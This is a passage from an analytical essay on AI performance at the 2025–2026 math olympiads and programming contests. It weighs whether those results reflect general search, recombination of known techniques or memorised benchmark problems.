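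An advanced version of Google's Gemini model solved the same five problems, also in ordinary language and within the time limit. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed its score of 35 points in Google DeepMind's announcement (2025). According to The Express Tribune, this was the first year the IMO officially coordinated with AI developers, and its judges certified the results of the developers that took part. Dawn (2025) reported that about 10% of the human contestants won gold and five had perfect scores.

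The models had the same time limit as the pupils, but other conditions differed. The El País article *Cómo los gigantes de la IA intentaron tomar al asalto el último* (2026), a reconstruction based on talks with a dozen people, calls the story of an AI medal false and says that nobody outside the companies knows how much time, energy or computing power they used. Google said that it had given its model a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, along with general hints on approaching IMO questions. The mathematician Terence Tao, who won IMO gold at 13, warned at the time that such details can change a result completely. He gave the example of a team leader who lets six pupils work on a problem together and submits only their best answer.

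This hides how much the systems relied on search and how much on stored patterns, though it doesn't make the proofs less correct. Noam Brown of OpenAI said only that the company's model thinks for hours.

### Problem 1, step by step

Problem 1 of 2025 was the easiest on the paper for humans. It concerns the points (a, b) for which a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b ≤ n + 1. These points form a triangle with n of them along each side; for n = 4 there are ten, arranged like bowling pins. A set of n different straight lines must cover all the points. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle, and contestants have to find how many of the n lines can be sunny. The answer is 0, 1 or 3 for every n from 3 upwards.

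**Trying the smallest case is standard.** For n = 3 there are six points: (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (2,1), (2,2) and (3,1). The vertical lines x = 1, x = 2 and x = 3 cover them all with no sunny line. The line x = 3 covers only (3,1), so tilting it about that point gives one sunny line. Three sunny lines also work if one joins (1,1) to (2,2), another joins (1,2) to (3,1), and the third joins (1,3) to (2,1). Finding these three lines takes some trial and error, but there are only 15 ways to split six points into pairs.

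**Ruling out two sunny lines is a standard step.** Suppose that exactly two of the three lines are sunny. The other is parallel to a side, and by symmetry we can assume it is vertical. Each sunny line meets the column x = 1 only once, so the two cannot cover its three points, and the vertical line must be x = 1. This leaves (2,1), (2,2) and (3,1). Any two of these lie on a line parallel to a side, so each sunny line covers at most one of them, and one point stays uncovered.

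The step to find is a proof that when n is greater than 3, at least one of the n lines must run along a side of the triangle. The triangle has 3n − 3 points on its edge. A line that doesn't run along a side meets the edge at most twice, so n such lines cover at most 2n edge points. When n is greater than 3, this is fewer than 3n − 3 (8 of 9 points when n is 4), so the lines would miss at least one point.

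**Reducing to the smallest case is a standard technique.** Because that line is not sunny, removing it and the points on it leaves the same puzzle with n − 1 in place of n and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this reduces the puzzle to n = 3, where only 0, 1 or 3 sunny lines are possible. Adding side lines to the three arrangements above extends them to every larger n.

Every olympiad textbook covers small cases, symmetry, counting and induction (reducing a case to the one before it). Even the step that the solver has to discover uses counting, though they have to think of counting the points on the edge. Someone who knows the techniques still has to decide what to apply them to, but here there are few candidates, and the edge of a figure is something to try early.

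This was harder for the models than it is for people. In Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Burnham compared their proofs with a reference solution by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen covers the reduction to n = 3 in one sentence, while Google's and OpenAI's models needed paragraphs of algebra. None of the publicly available models tested by MathArena, which runs models on recent contests, solved the problem. Burnham thinks the models lack the spatial intuition to see that removing a side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. The roundabout algebra is some evidence that Google's and OpenAI's models weren't reproducing a solution they had seen, although turning geometry into algebra is a well-known method.

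### Problem 3 and Problem 6

Problem 3 was the hardest problem the models solved, and its solution relies even more on known techniques. It concerns functions f from the positive integers to the positive integers such that f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. The task is to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such f and every n.

The condition holds for every a and b, so it is natural to try convenient values. Setting both equal to n shows that f(n) divides n^n. Trying primes shows that either f(n) = n for every n or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the second case, if an odd prime r divided f(n), setting a = n and b = r would make r divide r^n − 1, which is impossible because r divides r^n. Therefore f(n) is a power of 2. Setting b = 3 shows that f(n) divides 3^n − 1, and a standard lemma about the powers of 2 in such numbers gives f(n) ≤ 4n. Some function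 reaches this bound, so c = 4. Burnham described the approach as "do the obvious thing" and found that the models' proofs followed the human route with minor variations.

Neither company's model solved Problem 6. The task is to find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. Leaving the diagonal uncovered requires 4,048 tiles, but the minimum is 2,112. Burnham inferred from the marking scheme that no language model found this minimum, let alone proved it.

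One solution uses a theorem that Paul Erdős and George Szekeres published in 1935. Listing the column of the uncovered square in each row, from top to bottom, gives the numbers 1 to 2025 in some order. Let a be the length of the longest increasing sequence one can pick from this list, going left to right, and b the length of the longest decreasing one. The theorem implies that a × b is at least 2025, so a + b is at least 90. The solver must then show that the tiling needs at least 2025 + a + b − 3 tiles, which gives a lower bound of 2,112, and find an arrangement that reaches it.

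Many olympiad contestants know the Erdős–Szekeres theorem, so known techniques could also solve Problem 6. But the problem statement doesn't mention increasing or decreasing sequences, and the solver has to discover that the number of tiles depends on them. Burnham had described hard IMO problems as needing abstraction (deriving general truths about the subject), creativity (coming up with something new) and depth (carrying out many steps), and he thought this one needed a lot of all three. The necessary ideas were almost certainly in the training data of the 2025 models, so their failure suggests that they were limited by how well they could search for a combination far from those they had seen.

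### How much the 2025 results showed

Chen, a respected coach, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is very easy by IMO standards and 50 is "brutal". Burnham used these ratings, which are one person's judgement, to argue that the gold-level scores revealed little about new abilities.

| Problem | Field | Chen's rating | The human solution, in Burnham's view | The models in 2025 |
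|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | A single insight solves it | Solved with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind | Ground through it |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | The obvious approach works | Took the human approach |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Straightforward, with many cases | Took the human approach |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | The obvious approach works | Took the human approach |
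| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Long, creative and abstract | No correct answer |

An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 IMO had five problems rated 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000, so the medal threshold happened to fall in a large gap in difficulty. AI systems had already solved problems as hard as the first five. In May 2025 Google reported that Gemini's Deep Think mode had solved a USAMO problem rated 30. The public Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the IMO's Problem 3 in MathArena's test, though MathArena had the model generate 32 solutions for each attempt and select the best one itself.

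The hardest problem that any system had solved, by difficulty rating, was Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO, rated 40, which almost no contestant solved. Google's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, solved it by applying the given condition repeatedly, which produced a long and surprisingly tedious analysis of cases. All seven solutions in the organisers' marking guide instead built up general facts about the function. AlphaProof failed the two combinatorics problems, for which Burnham saw no similar approach. Together with a separate geometry program, it solved four problems, enough for a silver-level score, but it took two to three days, and experts first had to translate the problems into formal language.

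AlphaProof is close to the formal theorem-prover that Yudkowsky had said was compatible with his model of intelligence, so its silver medal was weak evidence against him. The 2025 systems matter more to the dispute because they were language models. Brown said that OpenAI's was not built for the IMO and used "new experimental general-purpose techniques". If so, the way OpenAI trained the model is much stronger evidence of generality than the five problems it solved, but the company has not described that training in any detail.

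OpenAI's researchers also made stronger claims about the problems. Wei wrote that they demand "a new level of sustained creative thinking", citing rough times for top humans of six seconds for a question from a grade-school benchmark and 100 minutes for an IMO problem. His colleague Sébastien Bubeck called the results "genuinely creative proofs for hard, novel math problems". The times support "sustained", but judging whether the work is "creative" requires reading the proofs, and Burnham found nothing in them that earlier models hadn't shown. He did credit the systems with reliability, because each had a single submission and produced five long proofs without a logical gap, in a format that no program can check.

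Burnham was not a neutral judge of his own forecast, though. Before the contest he had given only a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or 6. After language models solved Problem 3, he explained that it was unusually easy for a Problem 3. Chen's rating supports this, and Burnham had warned in advance that the colour of a medal could mislead. Still, he had underestimated language models by expecting them to solve only three problems.

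Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalls that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there.

### Perfect scores in 2026

The failure on Problem 6 did not last long. In July 2026, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu), solved all six problems of the IMO in Shanghai (Richard Chen, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). It was the lightest of the three models in its family. Huawei claimed the same score for its system Celia, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times (*AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, 2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

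The companies received the problems after the pupils had finished and had to answer within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said it had prohibited human intervention and that the solutions went to the IMO's organisers for grading. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), an article in a Romanian newspaper, also says the organisers graded both systems. AFP's report attributes the grading claim to the company and includes no statement from the IMO like the one Dolinar made about Google in 2025.

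AFP mentioned no official entry by OpenAI or Google, though it expected that other companies might announce scores in the following days. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, informally tested four systems on the questions, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. According to Jurnalul, agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the answers. An AI grader may overlook the same gaps as an AI solver, particularly when both come from one company, so these four scores deserve less trust than the two Chinese ones.

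A lucky gap in difficulty between the medium problems and the very hard ones can't explain a perfect score. Burnham had counted at least one hard combinatorics problem in eight of the ten IMOs before 2025, so full marks usually require solving the type of problem that AlphaProof failed to solve in 2024 and the language models failed to solve a year later. If the 2026 exam was typical in this respect, the new systems were much better at finding distant combinations of known techniques. The marks alone can't confirm this, because a proof that works through many cases earns the same seven points as one that relies on an unexpected connection.

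### What forecasters expected a gold medal to show

In a November 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected smoother progress than he did, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would have the technical ability to win gold at the IMO by the end of 2025. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win gold at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem. When Christiano posted these forecasts in early 2022, he proposed treating Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%.

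The gold came in the last of the four years, and Christiano accepted that the prediction had come true. He had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which did not happen under his definition. The hardest problem was normally Problem 6, but Problem 3 counted instead if Problem 6 was geometry, or if Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics. The second exception applied in 2024, so AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6 didn't count, regardless of the days it took. No system solved the designated problem in 2025 either.

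Yudkowsky had given the gold twice the probability Christiano had, so the result is one bit of evidence in favour of Yudkowsky as a forecaster. Christiano first wrote that Yudkowsky's opinions should then get twice the weight of his own, but he withdrew this as a general rule after a commenter objected that neither forecaster had put much effort into the question.

He also wrote that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he said the bet "doesn't bear that much on deep facts about intelligence", partly because he thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. So one of the two people who made the best-known forecast of an IMO gold said three years in advance that it would be a poor test of their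 deeper disagreements.

In the LessWrong thread, the person who bet $500 on a gold by 2026 argued that an AI would have to be good at both reasoning and search to win, and that such an AI should also become quite capable at tasks like designing games, given suitable training data. Another commenter expected the opposite, arguing that skills that seem to need a lot of general intelligence in humans often turn out to be separable from other abilities, as happened with game-playing programs. An IMO score can't show which of them is right, because their predictions differ only for other tasks.

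The bettor also said that a failure would have meant that search algorithms, rather than model size, were the main bottleneck. He divided reasoning into intuition (the quality of the first guess at each step) and search (how a system assembles steps into a whole solution). He thought that the models of the time were strong enough to learn good intuition from enough high-quality data, but that their search was crude. They wrote one line of reasoning to the end, checked it, and started again from scratch if it failed. Someone in the thread asked why failure should point to search in particular, when it could equally show that the individual steps were poor and that bigger models would help.

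That objection applies to success too. OpenAI credited its 2025 result to reinforcement learning, which can improve both a model's guesses and the way it explores, and to more computation on each problem, which allows more exploration. Good guesses might have been enough on Problems 1 to 5, where few steps were hard to find. Better search would have helped most on Problem 6, and the models' failure there fits the bettor's diagnosis. We would need to know how many false starts dots-note-3.0 and Celia made before they reached their proofs to tell whether search or intuition closed the gap in 2026.

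## How new are programming contest problems?

In a programming contest, contestants solve each problem by writing a program instead of a proof. The problem statement describes the input, the required output, and limits on time and memory. The organisers' computer, called the judge, runs each submission on hidden tests and usually accepts it only if it passes all of them within the limits. The statement seldom hints at a method, as *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022) notes, so contestants have to find one that is fast enough.

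Major programming contests, like the IMO, use newly written problems, but programmers have two advantages over people writing olympiad proofs. The first is a large public stock of named algorithms, often with code ready to copy. For example, Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest routes, and the fast Fourier transform multiplies long polynomials quickly. In one problem from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, contestants have to place a short string of 0s and 1s inside a longer one with as few mismatches as possible. With strings of up to a million characters, comparing every position directly could take 250 billion steps. A contestant who realises that counting mismatches is a form of polynomial multiplication can use the Fourier transform, and then only has to code the solution carefully.

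The other advantage is that programmers can run a candidate solution and discard it if it fails. Problem statements normally include a few sample inputs with correct answers. A contestant can also write a second program that is slow but obviously correct, and compare the two programs' outputs on thousands of small random inputs. A solver whose ideas work only one time in a hundred can often use these tests to find the one that works.

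### Where recognition ends

Colouring Game, a problem from the contest site Codeforces, shows how the two kinds of thinking mix. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to illustrate problems that depend on an observation. Alice and Bob take turns on a row of up to 500,000 cells, each red or blue. Alice picks two neighbouring cells, at least one of them red, and paints both white. Bob does the same, but his pair must include a blue cell. Whoever cannot move loses, and the program has one second to work out who wins if both play perfectly.

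Recognizing this type of game is not enough to solve the problem. An experienced contestant will think of the Sprague–Grundy theorem, the standard tool for such games, which assigns a whole number to each independent part of a game and combines the numbers to determine the winner. But the theorem requires both players to have the same moves available, and here Alice needs red cells while Bob needs blue ones.

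The best move is to paint over a red cell and a blue cell together, because this also removes one of the opponent's cells. Such moves leave the difference between the numbers of red and blue cells unchanged. Once no red cell is next to a blue one, each player can only use up their own cells, one per turn, so the player with more cells lasts longer. If the colours start out unequal, the player with the more common colour therefore wins. If they start out equal, whoever takes the last red-blue pair wins, and a player who makes any other move while such pairs remain loses. Both players are then competing for the same pairs, so the theorem applies after all.

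The rest is more routine. The row breaks up into stretches of alternating colours, and the program needs the theorem's number for each length of stretch. Calculating these up to length 500,000 would take around a hundred billion steps, but anyone who prints the first few hundred values can see that they eventually repeat every 34. Zheng and colleagues count noticing this as part of the insight, but mathematicians already knew the reduced game as Dawson's Kayles, and Richard Guy and Cedric Smith published its period in 1956. The reduction is the one step a solver couldn't have looked up under the name of any algorithm, and it takes only a few sentences to explain.

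### Knowledge, logic and observation

LiveCodeBench Pro is an attempt to measure this difference. Researchers from New York University, Princeton and several other institutions collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school pupils. They captured problems during the contests, before solutions appeared online, to reduce contamination. Medallists from international contests then labelled each problem by what would make it much easier for a contestant.

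| Type | What makes the problem much easier | Typical topics | Models in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-heavy | A ready-made template or a known theorem | Segment trees (for queries about stretches of a list), graph algorithms | Did well |
| Logic-heavy | Careful derivation, step by step | Combinatorics, dynamic programming (building answers from smaller cases) | Did about as well |
| Observation-heavy | One short insight | Game theory, greedy methods (taking the best-looking choice at each step) | Mostly rated below 1,500 |

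The ratings use the Codeforces scale, on which a contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, scored 2,116, which put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants. It scored above grandmaster level (2,400) in only three topics: combinatorics, segment trees and dynamic programming. Its rating was lower on greedy problems, although these had an average difficulty of 1,708, compared with 2,629 for the segment-tree problems.

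Zheng and colleagues attribute the pattern to training data. They argue that templates for knowledge-heavy problems appear there word for word, whereas a new insight can't be retrieved from memorised snippets. This is plausible, but they didn't compare individual problems with the data, and it doesn't explain all their findings. The models also did poorly on problems with many separate cases, where they tended to overlook edge cases, which looks more like carelessness than a lack of originality. *AetherCode* (2025), another test built from contest problems, reports a similar strength in "pattern-based tasks".

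Extra attempts helped more than one might expect if the models lacked insight. The rating of o4-mini-medium, the same model at a lower reasoning setting, rose from 1,793 with one try per problem to 2,334 with ten. Three of the five topics that gained most (game theory, greedy methods and case work) were ones the medallists had labelled observation-heavy. On such problems, a solver can often guess the key fact and submit a program based on it. The judge accepts a correct guess without a proof, while olympiad markers would give it few points. Some successes on observation-heavy problems therefore show only that one of the model's ten guesses was right.

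All 20 models scored zero on hard problems, those rated above 3,000, when given a single attempt, and o4-mini-medium still scored zero with ten. This widely quoted result is now out of date. GPT-5.2 later solved 5 of the 15 hard problems in one set, though each problem changes the rate by almost seven percentage points. A different set, from the first quarter of 2025, has been harder for models. On Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on LiveCodeBench Pro 25Q1*, a page that compiles results, the top entry from March 2026 has 96.6%, 75% and 5.9%, apparently for easy, medium and hard problems.

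A second aggregator, LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench Pro*, lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2,887. By the usual rating formula, a contestant with that rating would solve about a third of problems rated 3,000 and a smaller share of harder ones. Both sites copy scores from elsewhere, and neither figure covers the strongest models of autumn 2026. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), which reports results on the older and easier LiveCodeBench test, ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first on 1 September with 90.52%. The seventh-place model was less than three points behind, so that test no longer separates the leaders.

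### The 2025 collegiate finals

In September 2025, 139 university teams had five hours to solve twelve problems at the ICPC World Finals in Baku. OpenAI's system solved all twelve, and the best human team solved eleven. According to an OpenAI statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the system solved eleven problems on the first try and the hardest on the ninth. GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model wrote candidate programs, and the experimental model selected which to submit. GPT-5 had correct answers to eleven problems, and the experimental model solved the remaining one. OpenAI said it had not trained any model specifically for the contest. The models could compile and test their code but had no internet access.

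Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, including Problem C, which no university team solved. In Problem C, a network of ducts carries liquid to a set of reservoirs, and the goal is to fill them all as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many settings. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, describe how the model avoided trying them one by one.

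Gemini gave each reservoir a priority value. For any fixed set of priorities, dynamic programming finds the best setting of the ducts. By the minimax theorem, the priorities to use are those for which the best setting achieves the least. The graph of that result against the priorities is bowl-shaped, so a ternary search can find the minimum by repeatedly discarding a third of the remaining range.

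Every part of this solution is a named textbook technique, and weighting competing goals is a standard trick in optimisation. Lin and Cheng call it a "clever insight" and list the ability to "synthesize novel solutions" among the skills that such contests require. The combination is new because the problem was new, and it was evidently hard to find, as 139 strong teams failed to do so in five hours. But little about the methods is new, so the solution is poor evidence against the view that the model recombines stored techniques very well. The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were correct but did not examine the system that produced them.

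### The contests of 2026

The following year's AtCoder World Tour Finals are better evidence on observation. Przemysław Dębiak, a top competitor known as Psyho, described the algorithm division's problems as extremely heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement. That is close to what LiveCodeBench Pro calls observation-heavy, a type on which most models had rated below 1,500 a year earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. None of the twelve human finalists solved problems C or E.

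Two hours into the contest, the system had made several failed attempts at problems D and E. It solved D after about three hours and E later. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion, works on reasoning models at OpenAI, which sponsored the event. He said that these two problems were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen, and that the system had usually finished earlier contests in under an hour. He described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with "a small harness to scale compute at test time", meaning a program around the model that lets it use more computation on each problem.

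At the IOI in August, an AI system outscored every contestant. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a system built on a Nemotron model scored 535.4 out of 600 under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. Xu Qiwen of China had the top human score, 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

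The two victories support different conclusions about generality. OpenAI has said that it did not train its contest systems for each competition, though outsiders can't check this. By contrast, the Nemotron system was trained on 22,000 selected contest problems and then adapted to the IOI. Its win suggests that a system with practice on old problems and enough trial and error can now solve most problems the IOI's setters can invent, but it gives no reason to expect the system to do well in another field.

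### A familiar method with many steps

In *FormulaOne*, Beniamini, Dor and colleagues (2025) sought problems harder than those in contests, but did not seek novelty. They generated 120 programming problems about graphs (networks of points joined by lines) from a single formal language, in a domain that the training of leading models covers well. A theorem by Bruno Courcelle guarantees that every such problem has an efficient dynamic-programming solution if the graph is sufficiently like a tree, so the solver knows the general method in advance. The program works through the graph piece by piece and keeps a short summary of what it has processed. The hard part is deciding what the summary must contain.

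In one problem, each point has a weight, and the program must add up the weights of all sets of points that contain no "induced square" (four points joined in a ring with no diagonals). The program works through the points piece by piece and keeps a summary of the part it has processed. A point that has left the current piece may still be a corner of a square whose last corner hasn't appeared yet, so the summary must record which pairs of current points already share a chosen neighbour in the processed part. Leaving out one such detail makes the total wrong. Beniamini and colleagues wrote out a full solution to another problem and counted at least 15 interdependent steps.

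OpenAI's o3, which had a Codeforces rating above 2,700, solved less than 1% of the problems, even with ten attempts and explanatory examples. Beniamini and colleagues conjecture that the main reason is the depth of reasoning the problems require. If so, the result supports one part of Yudkowsky's argument, that some problems are hard because they contain many subproblems. It would also mean that in 2025 the patterns models used to win contests weren't enough to solve these problems. But the score dates from July 2025, and models have since solved some of LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems, on which they had scored zero at about the same time.

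If a model later succeeded on FormulaOne, it would show that it can carry out a long derivation, but most of the problems wouldn't require a new method. An algorithm substantially faster than the known ones would be an exception, and for many of the problems it would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how fast any program can solve certain logical puzzles.

### Contests with no known best answer

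In optimisation contests, contestants write programs for tasks such as routing or scheduling, where nobody can compute the best possible result, and the highest score wins. *ALE-Bench* (2025) turns past AtCoder contests of this kind into a benchmark on which a system can improve its program over many hours. A solver can't retrieve the best possible result from memory because nobody knows it, but it can retrieve good methods.

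AI systems went from respectable to dominant in these contests in little more than a year. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the Japanese company's ALE-Agent came 21st among 1,000 human participants in a live contest in May 2025. An OpenAI model came second in that year's ten-hour world final, behind Dębiak, whose score was about 9.5% higher, according to GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*. At the 2026 final, the organisers chose a problem meant to suit humans, but OpenAI's system still won easily. In Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, the final ranking used different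 inputs from the provisional scores, so a program tuned to the visible tests would have gained little.

More is known about how ALE-Agent won a smaller contest against 804 people in December 2025. The task was to plan production with machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on. The setters expected contestants to choose an overall plan with a simple method, then refine it by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. ALE-Agent also used annealing, but some of its changes rebuilt large parts of the plan at once. It also assigned a "virtual power" to machines that weren't yet running, as if they were already worth something.

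Sakana AI calls this a novel algorithm and evidence of "original scientific discovery". The setters' comments on the same page support a smaller claim. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests, said the solution went beyond what the setters had expected, but noted that the human runner-up used similarly large changes. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to require insight from experiments, which he considered a weakness of language models. When he read the logs, he didn't find the insight he had in mind, and he thought people were still better at finding it. He did find a vast number of attempts in promising directions, one of which led to a clever form of annealing he had not anticipated. The agent called language models 4,773 times in four hours, at a cost of about $1,300.

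### Whose search is it?

Generating programs and keeping the ones that work is search by Yudkowsky's broad definition. But his claim was about what training produces. If engineers write the loop that generates, tests and revises programs, then they, rather than training, have supplied something like the outer framework he allowed a shallow theorem-prover to have.

DeepMind's AlphaCode, from 2022, was an extreme case of generating and testing programs. It wrote up to a million programs per problem, discarded those that failed the sample tests, and submitted at most ten of the rest. The success of this method still depends heavily on the model. Suppose each program is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and the tests always recognise a correct one. The chance that at least one of N programs is correct is then 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 5,000 programs, this is over 99% if p is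 one in a thousand, but 0.0005% if p is one in a billion. Sampling therefore helps little when the model's guesses are almost never right. If a few thousand attempts are enough to solve a very hard problem, most of the narrowing of possible programs must come from the model rather than from repeated sampling and testing.

In Ginsburg's results on the 2025 IOI problems, one small model scored 130 points before special training and 291 after it. Adding a loop that generated, evaluated and refined varied solutions raised the score to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3. As a rough division, the training contributed 161 points and the loop 177. Without the loop, the model would have been far from gold.

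OpenAI's ICPC system is harder to assess. The company said that it used "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever" and that the experimental model itself chose what to submit. The first submission was correct on eleven problems, but these may not have been first attempts, because the models could write and discard any number of programs in their test environment before submitting one.

The slow success at AtCoder is also ambiguous. Dębiak thought that OpenAI's system was no longer limited to problems it could solve quickly. It may have learned from its failures on problem D and then searched in better places. But independent guessing can also succeed late, since a system with a small, fixed chance of success per attempt will sometimes need three hours. One could distinguish these explanations by checking in the logs whether later attempts built on what went wrong in earlier ones.

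Even a model that ran this whole loop unaided would have had a quick and nearly infallible test to guide its search. Generating, testing and revising is a general method in that it works for any problem with such a test, including formal proofs and many engineering simulations. The tasks that Yudkowsky considered dangerous can't be simulated in detail, so a planner has to judge most candidates without trying them. A system that can run its code has little need to develop that judgement in contests.

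## How much of the success is memory?

A solver who has read a problem's solution doesn't need to search for it. Even a small chance of this makes a success much weaker evidence of general search. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often contest problems get into the training data and how far the models' scores would fall without them.

### How problems get into the training data

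Most leaks happen without bad intent, because developers collect text from the web in bulk and contest problems are widely posted there. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points to repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub that store test problems next to their official solutions. Contestants also post solutions on forums soon after a contest ends, so a problem that no model could have seen on the day of the contest may be in the training data of a model trained a year later.

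Synthetic training data, which is practice material written by another model, can reintroduce test problems that a developer has removed. If that other model had memorised the test, some of its "new" problems will be the old ones with different names and numbers, and a filter that looks for exact copies will miss them. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, also count it as indirect contamination when a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the best benchmark score. This fits the model to the benchmark even if no version was trained on its problems.

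Contests can also repeat older problems by accident. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying round for the USAMO, had 30 questions in 2025. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for earlier versions of them with OpenAI's Deep Research and found 8 in similar form. For HMMT, a harder tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT, they found only 1 of 30.

One of the eight, the first AIME question, was nearly a copy of an earlier question on the website Quora. It asks for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, "17" stands for b + 7 and "97" for 9b + 7, and the Quora question asked in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Since 9(b + 7) is 56 more than 9b + 7, b + 7 must divide 56. This leaves b = 21 and b = 49, which sum to 70. A model that remembered the Quora page would only have to add the two bases.

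Another match was much looser. The AIME question asks for the positive integers n for which n + 2 divides 3(n + 3)(n² + 9). The older forum question has different expressions, so its answer doesn't help, but the same method solves both questions, which is to substitute the value of n that makes the divisor zero. When n = −2, the expression 3(n + 3)(n² + 9) equals 39, so n + 2 must divide 39, and n can be 1, 11 or 37.

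Balunovic and colleagues judged that the repeated problems were mostly easy and had little effect on the overall results. The true number of repeats may be higher, since a search tool can miss some versions.

### Scores before and after the cutoff

If leaks inflate scores, a model should do better on old contests than on equally hard new ones. MathArena makes this comparison possible by running models within hours or days of each contest, before anyone could have trained on it. By autumn 2025 it had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, with four attempts per problem on contests that require only an answer. Its public table marks every model released after the contest it was tested on.

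Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using human results to adjust for differences in difficulty. If the best 1% of contestants scored higher in 2024 than in 2025, a model at their level should show the same difference. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicted from their 2025 scores. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was about 40 points above its predicted score.

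The method assumes that an exam that is hard for people is equally hard for models, and the first problem of the 2025 IMO shows that this can be wrong. But the gap was much smaller on HMMT, which is less famous and so less likely to be in training sets. Differences in what people and models find hard wouldn't explain why one model had a gap of 40 points and others had almost none.

Leaks didn't account for most of the score, however. OpenAI's o1 came out in December 2024, two months before AIME 2025, and answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 84% for the top 1% of human contestants.

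A smaller comparison shows how hard it is to interpret such a drop. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) tested a small reasoning model with a training cutoff of July 2024. The model solved 58.5% of 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, but only 11 of the 30 from 2025 (36.7%). The researchers don't think memory was the main reason for the difference, because the model often hit its 10,000-token limit before reaching an answer, and did so more often on the new problems. It correctly answered every 2025 problem it finished.

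This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model that half remembers a solution will presumably find it easier to finish, so the higher completion rate on old problems could come from memory. But the older problems may instead be easier, as the sample goes back more than forty years. Oladri and colleagues do attribute one small difference to memory. When the model ran out of room on an old problem, the correct answer still appeared 6.6% of the time, compared with none of the 19 such cases on new problems.

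LiveCodeBench applies the same idea to programming. In 2024, Jain and colleagues collected problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and recorded when each had appeared, so that anyone can test a model on only the problems published after its training cutoff. A DeepSeek coding model did much worse on LeetCode problems from September 2023 onwards than on earlier ones, which suggests that it had trained on the earlier ones. Problems from a given period are free of leaks only for models that finished training before that period began. Claude Fable 5.1 scored over 90% on LiveCodeBench in September 2026, but nobody can rule out leaks without knowing which of the problems came out after its cutoff.

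### Half a question and a whole answer

Another way to detect memorisation is to show a model the beginning of a test question and see whether it can supply the rest. Wu and colleagues did this with MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from American school competitions. Qwen2.5-7B, also from Alibaba, saw only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and completed the question exactly as it appears in the test. The question asks how many values of n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and the model then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, continued the same words with a different question about divisors.

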